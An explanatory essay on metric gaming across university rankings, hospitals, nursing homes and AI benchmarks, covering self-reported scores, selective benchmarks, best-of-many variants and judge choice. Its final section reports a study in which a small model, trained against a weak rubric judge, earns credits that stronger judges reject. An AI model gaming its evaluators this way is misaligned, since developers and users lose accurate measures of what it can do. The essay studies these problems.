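Columbia's provost, Mary Boyce, announced that the university would review its data and submit none that year. In September 2022, according to the local news site I Love the Upper West Side, she acknowledged that Columbia had used "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies" for class size and terminal degrees. She did not say that anyone had falsified data. U.S. News then ranked Columbia 18th. Fortune (2022) quoted Thaddeus as saying it would be "ridiculous" to conclude from that rank that Columbia was worse than Cornell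 but better than Berkeley. Columbia later withdrew from the ranking, according to a TIME article excerpted by AALS, an association of law schools.

### The conviction at Temple

Prosecutors did prove intent at Temple University's business school in Philadelphia. From at least 2010 to 2018, the dean, Moshe Porat, had staff send false data to U.S. News and other publishers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Moshe Porat, et al*. The false data covered how many students had taken the standard admissions test, students' grades, work experience and debt, and the number of applicants the school admitted.

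U.S. News ranked Temple's online MBA first in the country for four years in a row. The part-time MBA rose from 53rd in 2014 to 20th in 2015 and 7th in 2017. Enrollment in the two programs grew quickly and brought in millions of dollars a year in extra tuition, according to *Former Temple Business School Dean Sentenced to Over One Year in Prison*.

A jury convicted Porat of wire fraud and conspiracy in November 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison and a $250,000 fine. According to *Moshe Porat, Former Temple Fox Dean, Sentenced To 14 Months In Prison* (Bleizeffer, 2022), the case was the first business school rankings scandal to reach a criminal court. One of his two accomplices, the former finance manager Marjorie O'Neill, admitted falsifying data on his instructions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported that both accomplices received probation and that the affair cost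 Temple millions in legal settlements. The Supreme Court declined to review Porat's conviction in 2025.

### Stopping the clock in New Zealand

False records and favorable readings can also occur in the same department. In 2009 New Zealand's government set a target for hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 95 percent of emergency patients within six hours, and published the results quarterly. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) studied four hospitals using records from 2007 to 2012 and 68 interviews. Staff at all four hospitals brought up gaming without being asked about it.

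Staff recorded patients as having left the emergency department while they were still there waiting for a bed or an ambulance, a practice the researchers call clock-stopping. One worker considered this unsafe. Hospitals also moved patients who were close to the time limit into short-stay units or observation beds, where the target no longer applied. These records were accurate, but the patients might still be waiting for a place on a ward. One hospital sent patients referred by family doctors straight to its short-stay unit and counted them as very quick emergency visits.

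To detect false times, Tenbensel and colleagues looked at stays recorded as lasting 360 to 369 minutes. About a tenth of them should have been exactly 360 minutes, the last minute that met the target. At Hospital 2 the share peaked at 24 percent in 2011, and Hospital 1 had an even larger increase.

They also measured the spike in ward patients leaving just before the limit, which is the percentage who left in the last quarter-hour minus the average for the quarter-hours on either side. If 9 percent left in that quarter-hour, 4 percent in the one before and 2 percent in the one after, the spike is 9 − (4 + 2)/2, or 6 points. In 2009 only Hospital 2, which had introduced its own six-hour target a year early, had a spike, and it was small. By 2012 Hospital 1 had a spike of over 8 points and the others had spikes of around 4. A spike is weaker evidence than an excess of 360s, because staff may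 really have moved those patients in time.

The final sign was an excess of very short stays. In 2012, Hospital 4 recorded 24 percent of its emergency patients as leaving within 15 minutes. These patients made the target easier to meet, but they do not explain the hospital's success. The hospital reported meeting the target for 97.8 percent of patients in the last quarter of 2012. If the same share of patients left within 15 minutes that quarter, excluding them all would lower the result only to about 97.1 percent.

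Gaming increased at all four hospitals between 2009 and 2012, but most of the real improvements for patients came in the first 18 months. Staff at every hospital could falsify times because nobody independent checked them, but the hospitals differed in their managers and available space. Hospital 1's managers put heavy pressure on the emergency department, which had few spare beds, so staff stopped clocks and moved patients into ward corridors. Hospital 4 gamed little until 2011, when it opened a larger department with a short-stay unit and its senior managers began pursuing the target.

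At Hospital 3, managers applied less pressure and some clinicians resisted taking waiting patients off the screen. It gamed less than Hospitals 1 and 4 and reached only 84.8 percent by late 2012, while the other three reported 94.9 percent or more. Its published result was low partly because of real delays, but also because it kept more accurate records. The four hospitals were mostly large and urban, so the study does not show how common gaming was nationwide.

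### Why publishers did not check

U.S. News relied on figures that colleges reported themselves, and outsiders could not easily check Columbia's. Most leading universities publish a standard form, the Common Data Set, that details their class sizes and faculty. Columbia prepared two such forms for internal use but released neither, so Thaddeus had to reconstruct its class sizes from thousands of directory entries.

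A publisher of rankings has little to gain from auditing its data. It must pay for the checks, and any false figure it finds casts doubt on its earlier rankings. Readers cannot see which ranking has better data, so they are unlikely to reward a publisher for auditing. Governments can also have reason not to audit. New Zealand's health minister pressed hospital chiefs to meet the target, and an audit might have made the policy look less successful.

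Some publishers also sell services to the universities they rank. QS, which produces a well-known world ranking, sells advertising, consulting and detailed ranking data. It does not disclose its clients, but Russian law requires universities to publish their large contracts. Of the 28 Russian universities in the 2021 QS ranking, 22 had spent a combined total of about $2.9 million on QS-related services since 2013.

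Universities with at least five such contracts rose by an average of 191 places between 2016 and 2021, compared with 74 places for the rest. These frequent clients had no significant advantage in the rival Times Higher Education ranking, which uses similar measures, so real improvement probably doesn't explain the difference. Comparing the two rankings suggests that frequent contracts raised a university's position by about 140 places, with a margin of error from roughly 15 to 265.

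Part of the gain may have come from the faculty-student ratio, which makes up a fifth of the QS score. Frequent clients gained 14 points on this measure and the others gained none, but the figures that both groups gave the Russian government showed no such difference. QS may have accepted generous figures more readily from good customers, perhaps without realizing it. The evidence for this is weaker, because the margin of error includes zero. Consultants may also have taught clients to use QS's definitions to their advantage, or to nominate sympathetic academics for its opinion surveys. The sample of 28 universities is too small to separate these explanations.

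### Payroll records in nursing homes

Medicare has rated American nursing homes from one to five stars since 2008, partly on staffing. Homes originally reported their own staffing, and only for the two weeks before their annual inspection, according to the Center for Public Integrity. A home could therefore bring in extra nurses for those two weeks and report them truthfully. An independent record later replaced this self-reporting.

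Medicare began collecting payroll data in 2016 and using it for the star ratings in April 2018, VUMC News (2019) reported. Nursing homes still submit the data, but they must list each employee's daily hours, which inspectors can audit against payroll and contracts. Kaiser Health News found that staffing was 12 percent lower on average than the homes had reported, and lower in seven of every ten homes, according to McKnight's, a trade publication. Researchers at Harvard and Vanderbilt found that 70 percent of homes had reported more staff than their payroll data showed. The gap was widest at for-profit homes, McKnight's reported.

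Not all of the 12 percent was false reporting. Some homes may really have had more staff before inspections. Barbara Bowers, a nursing researcher at the University of Wisconsin, told WPR that homes sometimes overstated their staffing deliberately but often did not keep track of it.

Daily records also showed problems that a two-week figure had hidden. *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes* (Williams, Zheng and White, 2019) found that staffing was about 17 percent lower on weekends than on weekdays, and registered nurses' hours were 38 percent lower. California Healthline reported that Medicare had announced it would lower the ratings of homes that went seven or more days without a registered nurse. Medicare could not have enforced this rule with the old reports.

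The payroll data fixed only the staffing figures. Homes still reported other measures themselves, such as pressure ulcers and pain, and David Grabowski, one of the Harvard researchers, urged Medicare to audit those more closely, according to McKnight's. *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes* describes a growing short-term workforce that Medicare's payroll-based turnover measure misses. A home that relies on these workers can look more stable than it is, though it may be using them because nurses are scarce rather than to game the rating.

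### Scores that developers submit

Developers of research agents often grade their own products. *Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover* (2026), for example, compares the developers' own RACE results for their agent with scores from the public leaderboard. FutureSearch lists its agent first on a forecasting benchmark that it built, although it has published the questions.

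Under the rules that Du and colleagues published in May 2026, developers who submit a score to DeepResearch Bench must also send the agent's raw reports, details of the model and a temporary key that gives access to the judge model. The organizers can then grade the reports themselves, so a developer who invents a score risks being caught.

The origin of the reports is less certain. Developers of open-source agents must link to code that reproduces the results, but developers of proprietary agents need only link to a product page or programming interface. The rules don't require a log of the agent's searches or state that the organizers will rerun the agent. A developer could edit the reports by hand or enter a specially tuned version of the agent, and the organizers might not notice. The leading agents in spring 2026 were proprietary, so outsiders could not inspect their code.

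Rerunning a commercial agent may not settle the matter either, because companies change their products without notice. Du and colleagues could not confirm whether Google's agent had changed while they collected its reports to use as references. Web pages change too. Epoch AI explains that FutureSearch, in another benchmark, gives agents saved copies of web pages so that later runs use the same material.

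SourceBench, a leaderboard for the quality of cited sources, has its own team validate and judge every official entry. Developers therefore don't control the grading, but each entry adds to the organizers' workload.

### Citations as an audit

A citation lets a reader check a sentence, much as payroll data lets Medicare check a staffing figure. Like Columbia's figures, an unsupported citation misleads readers whether or not anyone intended it to. FACT, the citation test in DeepResearch Bench, automatically checks whether cited pages support the statements attached to them. In the 2025 results, 78 percent of the cited statements from OpenAI's agent had support, or about 41 supported and 12 unsupported statements per report. Google's agent had about 25 unsupported statements per report.

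Salesforce AI Research's benchmark LiveResearchBench distinguishes three citation errors: a dead link, a link to an unrelated page, and a link to a relevant page that doesn't support the claim. Salesforce found that even the best systems were far from error-free. A reader can spot a dead link in seconds but has to read a relevant page to find out that it doesn't support the claim.

FACT checks only statements that have a web address attached. Suppose a report makes 100 factual statements and cites sources for 60 of them, and the cited sources support 48 of those 60. Its citation accuracy is 48/60, or 80 percent. If the agent learns to delete the 12 bad citations but keep the sentences, its accuracy rises to 100 percent and it still has 48 supported citations. The report still makes the same doubtful claims, but readers no longer have the links that would have helped them find the problem.

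*O-Researcher* (2026), a paper on training a research agent, describes FACT as a measure of "factual correctness", but a false claim would pass if it were copied accurately from an unreliable page.

A poor FACT result may also do little to lower an agent's ranking. DeepResearch Bench encourages developers to include their FACT results but does not require it. Du and colleagues announced the spring 2026 entries by their overall RACE scores. Before the RACE judge reads a report, software cleans up the citation formatting, because long or complicated citations can distort the judge's scores. The judge does not open the cited pages, and it may miss factual errors.

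Guestrin Lab's *DeepScholar-Bench Leaderboard* also measures claim coverage, or how well evidence supports a report's claims. If uncited claims count against the agent, deleting the 12 bad citations no longer helps, and the agent has to find better sources or drop the claims.

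## Choosing which cases, measures and versions are counted

A heart surgeon can lower the death rate on a public report card by operating better or by turning away the patients most likely to die. Turning them away is selection, which means choosing what goes into a score so that the result looks better than it would if everything were counted. Every number the surgeon reports is true, so an audit for false reporting would find nothing wrong.

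A clinic can improve its reported results by choosing which of its measures count, and an AI company can do so by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best result. The evidence of this selection is in the measures and results they left out, which outsiders often cannot see.

### Heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added each surgeon's. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Several studies found that New York's bypass patients then became less likely to die, and attributed the improvement to the published rates. But these studies included only patients who had the operation. If surgeons turn away the sickest patients, the death rate falls even if care doesn't improve.

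In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) avoided this problem by also following elderly Medicare patients who went to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so surgeons have little influence over who belongs to this group. The researchers compared changes in the two states with changes elsewhere over the same years. They used each patient's hospital spending in the year before treatment to measure how sick the patient already was.

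| Change in prior hospital spending, 1990 to 1994 | New York and Pennsylvania | All other states |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack patients | +8.5% | +9.4% |
| Bypass patients | −7.0% | +0.1% |

The mix of heart attack patients changed similarly everywhere, but the mix of bypass patients became healthier in the two states with report cards. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 percent of heart surgeons said that report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

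A heart attack patient's chance of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13 percent. The increase came entirely from patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients had fewer angioplasties, in which doctors open a blocked artery with a balloon.

On the held-out measure, the health of all heart attack patients, the sicker patients did worse. The share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, and they had more repeat heart attacks. Their one-year death rate rose by 0.8 points if New York's report cards are assumed to have taken effect in 1993, but showed no clear change if the assumed date is 1991. Healthier patients gained little from the extra operations. Meanwhile, the published measure, the death rate among bypass patients, fell by about one percentage point.

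Publication also probably helped some patients find better care. Sicker heart attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues treat as a rough sign of quality. The study covers only the first few years, and weak surgeons may later have improved or stopped operating. It also assumes that New York and Pennsylvania would otherwise have followed the same trends as other states. When the researchers compared them with only three neighboring states, sicker patients still had fewer operations and more heart failure, but the rise in costs was no longer statistically clear.

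A surgeon who wants to avoid risky patients may also rely on stereotypes about who is risky. *Racial profiling* (Werner, Asch and Polsky, 2005) compared how often white, black and Hispanic patients in New York had bypass surgery before and after the report cards. The racial gap grew by 2.0 to 3.4 percentage points relative to states without report cards, according to Prang and colleagues' figures for the study. It later returned to about its earlier size. These figures fit the concern that some surgeons treated race as a sign of risk, though they do not show what surgeons were thinking.

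The Commonwealth Fund, a foundation that supports health research, reports a more favorable result from a study it funded. Dana Mukamel of the University of California, Irvine, and colleagues concluded that New York's report cards can help minority patients reach better surgeons. Both findings can be true if fewer minority patients had surgery but those who did had better surgeons.

### The limits of risk adjustment

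New York already adjusted each surgeon's death rate for how sick the patients were. But surgeons know things about their patients that are not in the state's model, so taking difficult cases could still raise a surgeon's adjusted rate.

Suppose a surgeon of average skill has 100 patients. For 80 of them the risk of death is 1 percent, and the model predicts this correctly. For the other 20 the risk is 10 percent, but the model predicts 7 percent because it records that they have diabetes but not how advanced it is. The model therefore predicts 0.8 + 1.4 = 2.2 deaths, while on average 0.8 + 2.0 = 2.8 patients die. If the statewide rate is 2 percent, the surgeon's adjusted rate is 2.8/2.2 × 2, or about 2.5 percent. The surgeon can lower it to 2 percent without any gain in skill by turning away the 20 sickest patients.

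A more detailed model would shrink this advantage, but Dranove and colleagues give two reasons why selection could continue. First, poor surgeons may do almost as well as good ones on healthy patients, so they can hide their weakness by treating only those patients. Second, even if the model is right on average, results vary more for very sick patients, and a surgeon may fear the publicity from a few unlucky deaths more than they value the credit for a few lucky survivals.

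The correction also depends on diagnoses that hospitals supply. Suppose that under Medicare's readmission penalty, 20 of a hospital's 100 patients return within 30 days and the model's expected number is 18. The ratio of actual to expected returns is 1.11, and the hospital faces a penalty. If staff then search the charts and record every chronic illness they had left out, the expected number may rise to 21. That would lower the ratio to 0.95, even though the same 20 patients return.

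All the added diagnoses may be accurate. Around 2011, Medicare also began accepting up to 25 diagnoses on each claim instead of about ten, so records became fuller even at hospitals that weren't responding to the penalty. Fuller records improve risk adjustment if every hospital keeps them equally well. Otherwise, the hospital with the most thorough coders appears to give the best care. To detect this, Medicare can have independent reviewers code a sample of charts from each hospital, though this costs far more than running the risk-adjustment model.

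Hospitals can also change which returns count. Medicare counts a readmission only if the hospital formally admits the patient again. A hospital can keep a returning patient under observation, which Medicare treats as outpatient care even if the patient spends the night in an ordinary ward. Observation stays became more common around the time the penalty began, but this alone doesn't prove gaming, because Medicare's auditors were also refusing to pay for short admissions they considered unnecessary, which gave hospitals another reason to use observation. A count of every return, including observation stays and emergency visits, would be a good held-out measure.

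Institutions do not always take an opportunity to choose which cases are counted. Many hospital measures count only deaths within 30 days of surgery, so a hospital could improve its figure by keeping dying patients on life support until day 31. In *Using a National Representative Sample...*, Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues (2019) looked for a jump in deaths after day 30 in 1.7 million surgical admissions at 158 American hospitals, and found no significant jump at any of them. The test included only deaths in hospital and applied a strict threshold to each hospital separately, so it could have missed small effects. However, the survival curve for all the hospitals combined showed no visible drop either.

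Dranove and colleagues propose reporting results by illness instead of by operation. A report card on heart attacks would include patients whom surgeons turned away, so refusing to operate would no longer remove them from the figures. California and Wisconsin published report cards of this kind, and the researchers found no robust evidence of a shift in who had surgery in those states. This is weak support, because those report cards used less detailed data and the researchers doubted that the cards influenced doctors much in those years.

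A summary of Werner's research, *Publicly reporting quality information may inadvertently reduce, rather than improve, care quality*, suggests showing results only to the physicians concerned, which would give them less reason to avoid risky patients. But private reports prompted less effort than public ones in Hibbard's Wisconsin experiment, so keeping results private may also remove much of the benefit.

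### Students who start later, and tasks left out

Colleges can keep some students out of their admissions statistics by having them enroll later. The usual statistics on new students, such as average test scores, cover only first-year students who start in the fall. Some colleges offer applicants with weaker records a place in January, or invite them to transfer after a year elsewhere.

Suppose a college admits 850 students in the fall with an average SAT score of 1450 and 150 in January with an average of 1250. The average for all 1,000 is 1420, but the college reports 1450. January admission also serves the ordinary purpose of filling places left by students who drop out or go abroad for a semester. A publisher could remove the incentive to admit lower-scoring students in January, without judging anyone's motives, by asking for figures on everyone who enrolls during the year.

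Leaderboards for research agents can prevent this kind of selection more easily than hospital regulators can, because they can give every agent the same tasks. They still need a rule for tasks that an agent doesn't complete. In June 2026, the benchmark tracker Steel.dev listed a score of 65.3 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Perplexity's benchmark DRACO. The company OpenRouter ran the test, and the score covers only 93 of the 100 tasks because the model's content filters blocked the other seven. If those seven counted as zero, the score would be 65.3 × 0.93, or 60.7 percent.

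Steel.dev states the number of tasks, so the score won't mislead anyone who reads the note. Either figure can be right, since the lower one describes what a user with those 100 questions would get and the higher one describes the reports the model wrote. But a leaderboard has to apply one rule to every agent, or agents that refuse hard tasks will have an advantage over those that try them. Developers can also prepare specifically for a fixed set of public tasks, so some benchmarks keep theirs private.

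### Choosing the measures

Since 2017, Medicare has scored the performance of about 880,000 American clinicians and used each year's score to adjust their pay two years later. For the quality part of the score, practices can report any six of nearly 300 measures. A practice that is average overall can probably find six that it does well on.

*Changes in Patient Experiences and Assessment of Gaming Among Large Clinician Practices* (Roberts, Song and colleagues, 2021) tested whether practices choose this way, using an earlier Medicare program. Large practices had to publish patients' ratings of their care but could decide whether the ratings counted toward their pay. The researchers divided 301 practices into five equal groups by their first ratings.

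| Practices that counted the ratings toward pay | First year | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated fifth | 78.9% | 96.3% |
| Lowest-rated fifth | 65.9% | 67.9% |

The difference in the first year could be due to chance. Practices had not yet seen their ratings when they made that choice. Two years later they had seen them, and the gap had grown to 28 percentage points. Ratings changed little from year to year, so a practice with good ratings could expect to gain from including them again.

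Making the measures compulsory is the obvious remedy, and it makes comparisons fairer. Roberts and colleagues also tested whether compulsory publication improved care, and found no evidence that it did. From 2014, practices with 100 or more clinicians had to publish their patients' ratings, while smaller ones did not. The researchers used a separate survey to compare practices just above this size with those just below it. Patients' experiences did not improve more at the larger practices. The estimated difference was −0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.64 to 0.58, which is too wide to rule out a moderate improvement or decline.

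AI companies face no such requirement when they announce a product. If two equally good models take 20 benchmarks, each will lead on about ten by chance, and each company can publish a table of only those its model won. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra with scores of 98, 99.9 and 100 percent on three benchmarks. These scores may well reflect the model's general ability, but readers can't be sure without results on benchmarks that someone else chose. An agreed list of benchmarks on which every developer reports its results, including the poor ones, would help in the same way as compulsory measures for clinicians.

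### Companies that write their own benchmarks

A company that writes a benchmark chooses the tasks, the criteria, the judge and the rival products. Perplexity launched *DRACO* in February 2026 with its own agent in first place. A month earlier, *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) presented a benchmark from Google on which Google's agent came first.

| Benchmark | Company's own agent | Best rival | Judge |
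|---|---|---|---|
| DRACO | 70.5 | 59.8 (Claude Opus 4.6 with search and code tools) | Google's Gemini-3-Pro |
| DeepSearchQA | 81.9 | 79.0 (GPT-5 Pro) | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash |

Perplexity can make a good case that its benchmark doesn't favor its own agent. It drew the tasks from requests after which its users had expressed dissatisfaction, which should make them harder for its agent, if anything. Twenty-six outside experts helped write the criteria. The company sent a task back for revision if its agent scored above 90 percent, which happened with about 45 percent of the tasks. A rival's model graded the agents, and two other judge models ranked them in the same order.

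These safeguards are incomplete. The tasks reflect what Perplexity's customers ask, and the company added details such as the user's profession and the desired format, partly because requests with more context tend to succeed on its service. Its agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, while OpenAI's two agents dated from June 2025. A few months earlier, Perplexity's agent had trailed Google's and OpenAI's on Scale AI's ResearchRubrics benchmark. The agent's upgrade and the choice of tasks could each explain the reversal.

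Claude Mythos 5 has replaced Perplexity as the system with the highest published score. It led Steel.dev's June list with 86.4 percent, but Anthropic had graded its own models with another of its models as the judge. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent under that judge and 58.8 percent when OpenRouter used a Google model as the judge. According to the same list, Anthropic found that changing the judge can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the order of the models. A company that can choose its judge can therefore publish a much higher score without changing its model, and only scores from the same judge are comparable.

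DeepSearchQA leaves less room for judgment because its 900 questions have definite answers. A typical question asks for every country that meets certain conditions on population, life expectancy and vaccination. The main score, F1, penalizes both missing and wrong answers. Google's agent led on F1, but the two best systems answered almost the same share of questions perfectly, at 66.1 and 65.2 percent, each with a margin of error of about 3 points. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this near-tie. Ranking the systems by perfect answers would not have given Google a clear lead.

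The paper defends its results by explaining that three reviewers researched each question independently, and that Kaggle, a data science platform, ran the final evaluations and keeps the leaderboard open to new models. A rival can therefore disprove the claim by submitting a better agent. Kaggle is a weaker safeguard than an outside evaluator because it belongs to Google and some of the paper's contributors work there. In April 2026, Google's agent was still first among 13 models, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

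Neither lead proves that the company rigged its test. A company may honestly build its product and its benchmark around the same idea of good research, so that the product scores well. But it can also choose not to publish a benchmark on which its product does badly, and nobody outside would know. First place on a company's own benchmark is therefore weaker evidence than first place on someone else's.

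### How the best of many versions wins by chance

A developer can also choose which version of its product to report, without changing the test. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The website scores models by asking people to compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The researchers identified 27 private variants that Meta tested there shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Companies with access to private testing could publish the best score and withhold the rest.

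This raises scores even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose every variant deserves a score of 1200, but the limited number of votes adds a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The expected score of the best of *N* variants is

$$E[\text{best of } N] = 1200 + 10 \times e_N$$

Here *e*<sub>N</sub> is the average value of the largest of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw, 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27.

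| Variants tested | Expected best score | Chance that the best score is at least 10 points too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 | 16% |
| 2 | 1206 | 29% |
| 10 | 1215 | 82% |
| 27 | 1220 | 99% |

If each score has a random error of 10 points, a company that tests 27 identical models and reports only the best score can expect to gain 20 points without improving anything. An error of that size is realistic. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to the Arena, and they scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. Four other models ranked between the two copies. Singh and colleagues also simulated larger numbers of variants, but they report conflicting gains, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

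Real variants differ in quality, so part of the gain is usually real. If their true scores also vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 will score about 28 points above the average, with about half of that due to quality and half to luck. A company that ships this variant gives its users a better model, but the model's score is about 14 points too high. Scoring the winner only on new votes would remove this bias, as long as the company could not then switch to another variant.

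Private testing also benefits companies by giving them more of the questions that Arena users ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but its performance on other tasks improved little. The researchers disclose that many of them worked for Cohere, which competes on the Arena. LMArena disputed the paper's conclusions.

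Research agents offer the same opportunity. When the judge regraded the same reports on *DRACO*, scores had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. With that much error, the best of ten attempts would score about 0.5 points too high. A gain that small would still have been enough to change the leader on DeepResearch Bench in spring 2026. Scores would vary more if the agent wrote new reports for each attempt, so the real effect is probably larger.

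### The version on the leaderboard and the version for sale

Meta also entered a version of Llama 4 on LMArena that it did not release. This "experimental" version of Maverick, which Meta had tuned for conversation, ranked second at launch. The version that people could download ranked far lower when LMArena later tested it. Singh and colleagues point out that LMArena did not guarantee that a model on its leaderboard was the one available to the public.

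The software around a model can affect its score as much as the model itself does. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, presents a test in which an agent must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's standard setup and 99.9 percent on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its work. The adapted run cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard run.

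ARC Prize published both scores on launch day, but OpenAI based its announcement on the higher one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In November, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on the adapted setup and 70.3 percent on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted by commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

The lower score should not be treated as the true one, because the adapted setup uses features that OpenAI offers to customers and may be closer to how they use the model. The standard setup makes it easier to compare models from different companies. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, told The Decoder that using different settings for different companies raises "a potential parity issue" but is acceptable if the settings and the cost "are clearly reported". ARC Prize meets that condition by publishing both. If a company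 quotes only the higher score, readers can't tell how much of it comes from the setup.

A leaderboard can require every entry to be the product that customers get. This rule would have excluded the experimental version of Llama 4, but it would not stop a company from testing 27 variants and then selling the winner. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit private variants, for example to three at a time. In the calculation above, the score of the best of three equal variants is about 8 points too high, compared with 20 for the best of 27. The limit would have to apply to the total number of variants, because a company could otherwise test three new ones every week.

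For research agents, a leaderboard's organizers could run the tasks themselves through an ordinary paid account. The developer could then neither submit a special version nor choose among several attempts. DeepResearch Bench instead relies on reports that developers submit, which is cheaper and allows it to list more agents. Using a paid account would not prevent a company from tuning its commercial product to the public tasks. Each score would also need a date, because it would describe the agent only as it was on that day.

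## Winning over the judge without meeting the criterion

Even if a leaderboard's operators check its data, give every agent the same tasks and test the product that customers buy, a judge still has to decide whether a report meets each criterion. Suppose a criterion asks for three side effects of a drug, with an explanation of each, and a report names three without explaining any. A hasty judge may mark the criterion as met, crediting the report for explanations it doesn't contain, even though the rubric is sound and the report contains no false data.

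### College presidents as judges

U.S. News asks college leaders to rate hundreds of other colleges from 1 to 5, but few of them can know much about the teaching at more than a handful. They can answer "don't know", but many of the ratings they give must be based on a college's name. The education researchers Michael Bastedo and Nicholas Bowman found that a college's published rank influenced its later reputation ratings, even after accounting for changes in its quality, so the survey partly measures U.S. News's own earlier rankings.

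Colleges also advertise to the people who fill in the survey. Law schools, which U.S. News ranks partly by a similar survey, are known for mailing one another glossy brochures about new professors, centers and conferences. The brochures may be accurate, but they make a school more familiar without showing whether its students learn more. Average ratings barely change from year to year, so much of this money is probably wasted.

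The respondents compete with the colleges they rate. In 2009, Catherine Watt, an administrator at Clemson University, told a conference that Clemson's leaders rated all other universities' programs below average. Clemson denied acting unethically. That year, reporters obtained the survey form of the University of Florida's president, who had given his own university the same top rating as Harvard and rated Florida's other public universities lower.

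One such form does little damage. If 200 people rate a college and one gives it a 1 instead of a 4, its average falls by 0.015 points. Averaging over many judges dilutes one judge's bias, but it does not remove a bias that most of them share, such as a preference for famous names.

### Hospitals during inspection week

Hospital inspectors can watch the work directly, but only during their visits. Inspectors from the Joint Commission, the main American accrediting body, arrive unannounced and usually stay for less than a week. Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena studied these visits at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012, comparing Medicare patients admitted during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before and after it.

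Of the patients admitted during inspections, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.01 to 0.22. The gap was larger at major teaching hospitals, where the death rate was 5.93 percent during inspections and 6.41 percent otherwise. The patients were similar in both periods, so hospitals do not seem to have turned away the sickest. The researchers found no significant change in the complications they measured, so it is unclear what staff did differently, though they may have paid closer attention.

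The better care was real, and some patients may have survived because of it. But the inspectors draw the wrong conclusion, because accreditation lasts about three years and they saw the hospital in an unusually good week. A research agent would mislead its judges in the same way if it worked harder on questions that resembled benchmark tasks than on ordinary users' questions.

### Training against a weak and a strong judge

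*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a model's apparent progress in training comes from a judge's mistakes. The researchers work at Scale AI, which also publishes ResearchRubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and 19,806 science questions, each with its own weighted rubric. The model answered without searching the web, in at most 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words).

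For each subject, they trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, changing nothing else. A panel of three more capable models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the answers but did not influence the training.

The panel's verdicts show which of the model's gains were false. At checkpoints 25 training steps apart, the researchers looked for new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge marked as met but had not marked as met at the previous checkpoint. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it. The exploitation rate is the share of new credits that are wrong, counted by weight:

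$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria, with weights of 5, 3 and 2. All three panel members accept the first credit and reject the second, and two of them reject the third. The exploitation rate counts only unanimous rejections, so it is 3/(5 + 3 + 2), or 30 percent. Counting majority rejections as well would make it 50 percent, so requiring unanimity gives the lower estimate.

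| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training score rose steeply in both subjects, while the panel's score rose much less and then leveled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 about halfway through training, then slipped to 0.36. The model therefore learned something useful early on, but most of its later gains appeared only in the weak judge's scores. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also rose by about 25 points.

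The rate could have risen even if the model did not get better at fooling the judge. As the model runs out of criteria it can learn to meet, mistaken credits make up a larger share of the new ones. Some new credits are also accidental, because the model words its answer differently at each checkpoint. In either case, a developer who saw only the training score would have believed the model was still improving.

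Mahmoud and colleagues used OpenAI's HealthBench as a held-out measure for the medical runs. The untrained model scored 0.214. With the weak judge, the score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. They ran each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results vary between runs.

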